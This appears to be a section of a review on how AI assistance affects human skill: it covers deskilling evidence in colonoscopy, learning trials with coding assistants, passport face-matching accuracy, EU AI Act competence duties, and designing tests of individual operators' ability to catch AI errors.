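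The staggered design needs many operators because few of them switch at any one time. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing agreement, it needed at least 175 operators to estimate the average global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when the habit was strong (20 points), and about 3,700 when it was weak (5 points).

One review examined 274 trials of algorithmic assistance published between January 2023 and June 2026. In every trial, some people used a tool repeatedly, but only 51 trials (18.6%) looked at whether the effect changed with use or persisted after the tool was gone. That count is approximate because an AI program made the first classification and the human reviewer changed 36 of its labels on this question. The median participant made 28 decisions, which leaves little time for a skill to fade.

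### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling among doctors comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. From then on, the centres switched it on or off at random according to the date of the examination. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

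In the three months before the tool arrived, endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, the figure was 145 of 648 examinations done without the tool (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who worked without the tool over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could also have affected the results. Nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas, so a lower detection rate could mean that fewer patients had them.

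Patients in the later period were slightly younger (median age 59, compared with 62), which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. But the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, so the two groups could have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

The centres also did more of these examinations because Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists. The number in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, even though the researchers excluded the first 100 at each centre after the tool arrived. Endoscopists may have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Their total workload may have risen less sharply, however, because the screening work had stopped.

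Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the tool switched on. That was 2.9 points more than they found without it in the same months, but less than they had found before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of such tools because the doctors' unaided performance had declined, as in the invented example where a benefit of 8 points looked like 14. But the figures could also reflect a change in patients or workload, which would lower detection whether the tool was on or off.

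The fall also differed between centres. Based on the published counts, it was about 12 percentage points at one and less than 1 at another. The centres with the highest initial rates fell most, and Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Without the centre that fell most, the overall rate went from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference that could be due to chance, though excluding the largest fall makes a decline harder to detect. The number of advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) found per examination did not change.

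In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the fall as *skill reallocation*. When a tool reliably detects growths, doctors may practise spotting them less and concentrate on other tasks, such as bringing more of the bowel wall into view. They argue that this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the tool is absent or misleading. In reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses and call for trials with careful control groups to establish whether the effect is real.

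### Studies that found no fall

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows the share of their 5,013 examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With the tool | After removal |
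|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the inexperienced group while they had it. Neither group's results after losing the tool differed significantly from its results before getting it. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 points, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland.

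Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using the tool on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Deskilling might therefore be temporary. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the tool, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The trial had no group that never used the tool. About 17 months passed between the inexperienced group's first and last phases, so ordinary practice could have improved their results or offset a loss of skill.

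A Japanese study fits less well with the idea that the fall in unaided detection occurs while doctors are still using the tool. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers three years at one centre where half the rooms had a tool, so endoscopists worked sometimes with it and sometimes without, as in Poland. Their unaided detection did not decline. Those who had found many adenomas before the tool arrived improved further, and the others showed no significant change. The study did not assign patients at random, and in *Reply to Henry and East* the researchers acknowledge that it is hard to separate the tool's direct effect from any skill doctors gained by using it.

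### Learning less in the first place

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how using AI affects people who are learning something new. They recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who regularly programmed in Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. All completed two programming tasks with Trio, but only half could use an AI assistant. They then took a 14-question quiz.

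The engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where the research took place. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for this 17-point gap runs from 4 to 30 points. The group with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, the skill of working out why code is wrong.

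None of these engineers knew Trio beforehand, so they had no skill in it to lose. The trial shows that people learned less with AI, whereas Budzyń and colleagues reported a decline among experienced doctors. The trial also tested the engineers soon after a short session. Engineers who spent months with the library might catch up, or fall further behind if they kept delegating the work.

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) is a case study of much longer exposure. An accounting firm stopped using software that had automated its work on fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, and its accountants found that they had lost some of the knowledge they needed to do the work themselves. This is closer to deskilling in the strict sense, and it suggests that people may not notice the loss until the software is gone. But the study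 covers one firm and has no test scores from before the automation, so it cannot show how much skill the staff lost or how many of them had never learned the task.

### Assistance that improved later unaided work

Some studies have found that people do better alone after using AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three endoscopists who trained with a tool and three who trained without one, using each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations after training. Those who trained with the tool found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel. The researchers suggest that frequent alerts during training had taught them to look more carefully.

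This is weak evidence because each group had only three doctors. The published confidence interval, 2.9 to 7.6 points, is based on the 6,000 patients and doesn't account for the chance that one group happened to include more careful doctors.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a randomised experiment with students, gives better evidence. A study session without AI raised test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI increased that gain by roughly a quarter. Some of the advantage from AI remained a week later. However, students who had used AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated their scores.

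What people asked the AI to do seems to matter. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares several such trials, reports that the gains in this experiment were concentrated among people who asked for explanations. Those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once they had to work without it. In other trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI reduced later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. Similarly, InfoQ (2026) reported that among the engineers who learned Trio, those who asked the AI about concepts scored 65% or more on the quiz, while those who had it write their code scored below 40%.

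In all these comparisons, people chose how to use the AI. Those who asked for explanations may have already been more interested in learning, and might have scored higher even without help. Researchers could test whether the type of help makes the difference by randomly assigning people either an assistant that only explains or one that supplies answers.

Colonoscopy tools may work more like hints. They mark a suspicious spot but leave the doctor to steer the camera, inspect the bowel and decide whether the spot is a growth. When a trainee overlooks something, the mark also shows where it was. Trainees in the study by Orzeszko and colleagues were also supervised, which gave them another source of correction. Experienced doctors have less to learn from the marks, which might be why trainees' results improved while experts' fell. But the Norwegian trial gives this idea little support. It followed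 inexperienced and experienced endoscopists through the same three phases with the same tool, and neither group's unaided results changed significantly.

### When the loss of unaided skill matters

Unaided skill is most obviously needed when the tool is unavailable. In the invented example, when the tool works, doctors who regularly use it are 8 points more accurate than colleagues who never had it, but when it fails they are 6 points less accurate. Their average accuracy is higher as long as the tool works in more than 43% of cases. Few hospitals would keep a tool that failed in anywhere near 57% of cases, so brief outages are a weak argument against using one. Failures matter more if they last for days or affect every doctor in a region, because patients then have no better doctor to go to.

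Operators also need some of this skill to check the tool while it is working. Dermatology physicians using CORA caught its mistakes only when their own first answer had been right, which happened in 48 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong. If they had been right in only 38 and had stuck with the same share of those right answers, they would have missed about six more of CORA's mistakes across the 736 decisions. The increase is small because CORA was seldom wrong.

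The same concern motivated the trial with engineers. DevClass (2026) quotes the trial's researchers as warning that supervising more capable AI becomes harder "if humans have weaker capabilities". The large gap on debugging questions suggests that delegating work may weaken the ability to find faults in it. But finding faults may not require every skill the tool replaces. A doctor who can no longer spot small growths quickly might still recognise that a spot the tool has marked is only a fold in the bowel.

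The experts who now check AI tools mostly learned their work without them, as many of the call screeners in Allegheny County had. If trainees never reach the same level of skill, an organisation may not notice until its experienced staff retire. Trainees' results with the tool will reveal little of the problem. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found, in an experiment with logic puzzles, that people's performance while using AI overstated how well they later did alone.

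Van de Sande and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the tool switched off. In the invented example, switching the tool off for one in 20 real patients would lower regular users' overall accuracy by 0.7 points, unless the practice restored some of their skill. Practice on simulated cases avoids that loss of accuracy, and because the correct answers are known, hospitals can also use these cases to check whether a doctor's unaided skill has changed.

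## Testing whether a particular operator is competent

Most of the figures so far are group averages, but an employer has to assess individuals. A department may know that its doctors catch about half of a tool's errors without knowing whether a particular doctor catches 20% or 80%. European law will soon require many employers to determine whether individual operators are competent, but it does not specify how.

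### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act places duties on *providers*, which develop AI systems, and on *deployers*, which use them at work. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this includes enabling overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, and they believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*) and to give them the support they need.

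Neither article sets a performance threshold, such as a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lowered expectations about general knowledge of AI. Organisations must now support their staff's AI literacy but do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The amended text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* keeps Article 26's wording on competence.

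The amendment also delayed these duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For some of those products, the Commission may relax parts of Article 14 if existing product law protects people equally well.

Without a threshold, employers can easily treat competence as a matter of paperwork. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams often assume that an organisational chart proves they have competent oversight. Gaube and colleagues list who is qualified to oversee AI among the field's open research questions.

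It is also hard to prove in court that automation bias affected a decision. Laux and Ruschemeier note that nobody may know what the unbiased decision would have been. Even when the correct decision is known, the operator might have made the same mistake without the tool. In the study of acute respiratory failure, wrong advice accounted for only about a quarter of the mistakes that followed it, so a court could not safely blame it for any particular mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the duty to make people aware of the bias falls on the provider, although the deployer controls some of its causes, such as how work is organised.

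### Passport officers and face recognition

Employers often take experience as a sign of competence. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested whether experience indicates competence among staff at the Australian Passport Office. When someone applies for a passport, software searches existing passport photos and lists similar faces. An officer then decides whether any of them is the applicant, because a match under another name may mean fraud.

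In the experiment, each list showed eight faces, and half the lists included an older photo of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not in the list. Each participant judged 180 lists.

| Group | People | Correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% | 51.9% |
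| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% | 30.9% |

The review staff checked about 60 such lists a day in their jobs, yet did no better than untrained people. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% without catching any fraud. The task was hard partly because the software had picked the most similar faces from more than a million passports, and partly because the two photos of an adult applicant were nearly ten years apart on average.

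Staff had worked at the office for between two months and 26 years, and those with longer service were not more accurate. Among the review staff, the correlation between years of service and accuracy was −0.25. With only 24 people, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.59 to 0.17, so a small benefit from experience is possible but a large one is unlikely. One plausible reason is that officers seldom find out about their mistakes. Only about one application in 400 is fraudulent, according to one estimate that White and colleagues cite, and an officer who misses one may never hear of it.

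The examiners had more training than the review staff and regularly discussed their decisions with other specialists. Their better results do not show that the training works, since they may have gone into the job because they were naturally good at it. Their advantage came from choosing the wrong face less often. When the applicant was on the list, they wrongly answered "not there" about as often as everyone else.

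Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. If people of equal ability had each completed 180 lists, chance would have put most of their scores within about 7 points of their average, so these were real differences in skill. White and colleagues therefore suggest that employers select staff by testing them on the task. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports an earlier experiment that supports this suggestion. Officers who compared photos with the people presenting them accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photos, and the most accurate officers were not those with the most experience or training.

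*Improving face identification with specialist teams* later built on these results by examining which staff should check candidate lists and how to select them. It used two versions of the task, each with 80 application photos. An employer could also use the two versions to select people on one and confirm the choice on the other, since some of the best scorers on any single test were partly lucky. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites studies in which people became considerably worse at spotting that two faces differed as a long session went on, and also when they were short of time. A short test in a quiet room may therefore overstate how well an officer performs at the end of a shift.

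For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, as Blue Note Logic's *Deployers's obligations* sets out. If two officers each accepted 14% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, about 2% of false matches would get past both. The true figure would probably be higher, because a look-alike who fools one officer is more likely to fool another.

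### Self-assessment and course certificates

The logic-puzzle experiment in *Knowing About Knowing* suggests that asking operators how well they perform is an unreliable test of their competence. Between a third and a half of the participants overestimated how many of the first six questions they had got right. These people averaged 45% correct, compared with 61% for those who estimated their score accurately. They were also less likely to switch to the right answer when they were first wrong and the tool was right, doing so 27% of the time, compared with 58% for the accurate group.

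The experiment shows how often an employer would overrate people by relying on their own estimates. It doesn't prove that overconfidence caused the poor results, because the grouping itself produces part of this pattern.

More accurate self-assessment did not reliably improve performance either. Some participants took a short tutorial that showed them the correct answers and explained their mistakes. Among those who had initially misjudged their own score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14, though some of that fall is probably regression to the mean. Across the whole group, neither accuracy nor how appropriately people relied on the tool improved significantly.

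A course certificate shows that someone attended, and perhaps that they learned some facts about AI. Planted errors misled some of the physicians in Pakistan despite their training. Few tests of "AI literacy" measure performance either. Peh and colleagues cite a review that found 16 such scales, only three of which did.

### Work samples

A more direct method is a *work-sample test*, in which candidates do a piece of the job. Peh and colleagues are developing one for people who work with an AI assistant. However, the assistant may be able to do the task alone, so a candidate could get a good mark by pasting in the question and submitting the reply.

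Markers judge the finished work without asking who drafted it, because the employer will receive the same document either way. Each task has a list of objectives, and a candidate meets an objective only if all the evidence for it is present. To pass, the candidate must meet every objective in the basic and skilled bands. A serious mistake, such as sending private data to an unapproved tool, limits the result however good the rest of the work is.

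Peh and colleagues separate the person's contribution from the AI's in three ways. They first run the AI alone on each task and revise any task it does too well on. After candidates hand in their work, they answer questions about it without the AI. Markers also review what candidates told the AI and which data they gave it. The second check has a precedent in programming courses, where about a third of students struggled to explain code they had submitted, including many whose code passed every test.

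The chance that someone can pass a task by copying, or by some other effortless method, is its *AI floor*, *c*. If a candidate can do the human part of the task with probability *F*, and otherwise copies, then

chance of passing = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *F*

Suppose one candidate can do the human part 40% of the time and another 80%. With a floor of 10%, they pass 46% and 82% of the time. With a floor of 50%, they pass 70% and 90% of the time, so a 40-point difference in skill produces only a 20-point difference in pass rates. Under the model, a test made of tasks with a 50% floor needs three times as many tasks as a test with no floor to measure people of middling ability equally precisely.

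Peh and colleagues currently use five trial runs, which are too few to show that the floor is low. Even if the AI fails a task in all five, its true success rate could be as high as 45% (the upper 95% confidence limit). It takes 29 failures in a row to bring that limit below 10%.

To estimate reliability, they use *generalisability theory*, which separates real differences between people from other reasons why scores vary:

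reliability = V(people) ÷ (V(people) + [V(tasks) + V(AI) + V(markers) ÷ *m*] ÷ *n*)

Each V is a variance, *n* is the number of tasks and *m* is the number of markers. V(tasks) reflects how far a person's score depends on which tasks they get. V(AI) is included because the same request can produce a good reply for one candidate and a bad one for another. If the four variances are 1, 3, 0.5 and 0.5, then with one marker, four tasks give a reliability of 0.50, 16 give 0.80 and 36 give 0.90. A second marker would raise the reliability for 16 tasks only to 0.81, so in this example money is better spent on more tasks.

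Nobody has yet estimated these variances for the new test, and all the published evidence comes from simulations. Only one of the 155 runs that submitted the AI's answer unchanged reached the pass standard. That is encouraging, but the researchers had revised many tasks until the same AI failed them, so unchanged answers from another model may score higher. The test is designed not to measure job knowledge, so it supplies every fact the tasks require. A hospital, for example, would still have to test separately whether a doctor can read a scan.

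In the simulations, when the AI received a draft with errors and the source material, it corrected all the errors in every run. A candidate who can consult a second AI may therefore pass a test that uses planted errors without noticing any of them.

### How many errors one person has to face

Suppose an operator catches 8 of 10 planted errors. The 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from 49% to 94%, so they might miss half of all errors or almost none. (This is the Wilson interval, which Peh and colleagues recommend for reporting such results.) The interval narrows slowly as the number of errors grows:

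| Errors caught | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 20 of 25 | 61% to 91% |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 160 of 200 | 74% to 85% |

On a test with 10 errors and a pass mark of 8, someone who catches 60% of errors in the long run has a 17% chance of passing. If they can take the test three times, with new errors each time, their chance of passing at least once is 42%. Someone who catches 80% in the long run fails 32% of the time. An employer who used this test to decide who may oversee a tool would wrongly pass and wrongly fail many people.

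Waiting for real errors takes too long when the tool is accurate. With the lung-pathology tool, a pathologist would need to read about 4,300 cases to see 100 errors, and someone would have to establish the right answer for every case.

### Errors planted in live work

Many airports collect more trials by using software that adds images of weapons or explosives to X-rays of real bags. If the screener flags the bag, the software displays a message that the threat was fake. If not, it records a miss and notifies the screener. Over months, this builds a long record of each screener's performance under ordinary working conditions. White and colleagues suggest that managers at passport offices could similarly insert known matches into candidate lists.

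The method has several drawbacks. Fake threats are far more common than real ones, so a screener who catches most of them may still be less likely to notice a real one if the fakes stop. Fakes can also look artificial or become familiar with repetition. They may also lead people to raise more false alarms, as they did in simulated breast screening, so managers need to count false alarms as well as catches.

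Testing an operator with wrong AI advice about a real patient might harm the patient, whereas missing a fake gun in an X-ray harms nobody. It is safer to insert old cases whose outcomes are known, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. They inserted an average of fewer than four cancers per radiologist, which was enough to study the group but far too few to judge any one radiologist.

### A test plan for one role

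For example, a passport officer might use software that compares an applicant's photo with an existing passport photo and recommends "same person" or "different people". The officer can accept the recommendation or refer the pair to a specialist. The test pairs include photos from genuine renewals, which are known to match, and photos of different people who look alike. The numbers below are illustrative, and an office would need to adapt them to its own software and staff.

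| Part | Pairs | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided: photos only | 100, half of them matching | At least 78 correct |
| Aided: recommendation is wrong | 80 | At least 56 referred |
| Aided: recommendation is right | 320 | No more than 32 referred |

The 500 pairs take two and a half hours at 18 seconds each. The office should spread them over five half-hour sessions, including some late in a shift, and mix the wrong recommendations at random among the right ones. Officers should know that some recommendations are wrong, but not how many. They should have no access to other AI tools.

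Where possible, the wrong recommendations should be mistakes the software has really made, since errors invented by the office may be easier to spot. Half should be false matches and half missed matches, because a false match could lead to an innocent person being accused and a missed match could let a fraud through. The office should report the two catch rates separately, though each will be based on 40 pairs and so be less precise than a combined rate. An officer who catches 28 of 40 has a 95% interval of 55% to 82%.

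The pass marks are set above the minimum acceptable rates to allow for luck. Suppose the office wants officers who catch at least 60% of wrong recommendations. If the pass mark were 60%, or 48 of 80, about half of the officers with a true rate of exactly 60% would pass. With a pass mark of 56, only about 4% of them would. An officer with a true rate of 80% would pass 99% of the time, but one with a true rate of 70% would pass only slightly more than half the time. The unaided pass mark is set the same way, for a minimum true accuracy of 70%.

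The limit on needless referrals depends on how many specialists the office has. If the software is wrong in 2% of live cases, an officer who just meets both aided pass marks would refer 112 of every 1,000 pairs, 14 with software errors and 98 without. An office with few specialists may need a stricter limit, even though officers would then probably miss more errors.

The aided part should not have a single pass mark for overall accuracy, because an officer who accepted everything would be right on 320 of the 400 pairs (80%), while one who just met both pass marks would be right on 344 (86%). Separate marks distinguish them clearly because the first officer refers none of the wrong recommendations. Before using the test, the office should check that other effortless strategies also fail. Referring every pair, or 70% of pairs at random, would fail on the third part.

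One in five recommendations in this test is wrong, so officers may be more alert than they are at work. After they pass, the office could insert one old pair with a wrong recommendation for every 100 live ones. At 60 checks a day, each officer would see about 130 planted errors in a working year. The officer should learn the correct answer after each one, and no decision about a real applicant would depend on the planted pairs.

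When the software changes, officers need to take the aided part again. Peh and colleagues treat a new model as a new version of the test, because tasks the old model got wrong may be easy for the new one. The office would replace pairs that the new software gets right with pairs that it newly gets wrong. It should keep perhaps 20 pairs that both versions get wrong. If officers do as well as before on those 20 but worse on the others, the new mistakes are probably harder to spot. Twenty answers from one officer are too few to show this, but 50 officers would provide 1,000.

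The office should also repeat the aided part if it changes the software's confidence threshold for reporting a match, since that changes which errors reach the officer. The unaided scores remain valid after such changes, but officers should retake the unaided part every year or so in case their own skill has faded.
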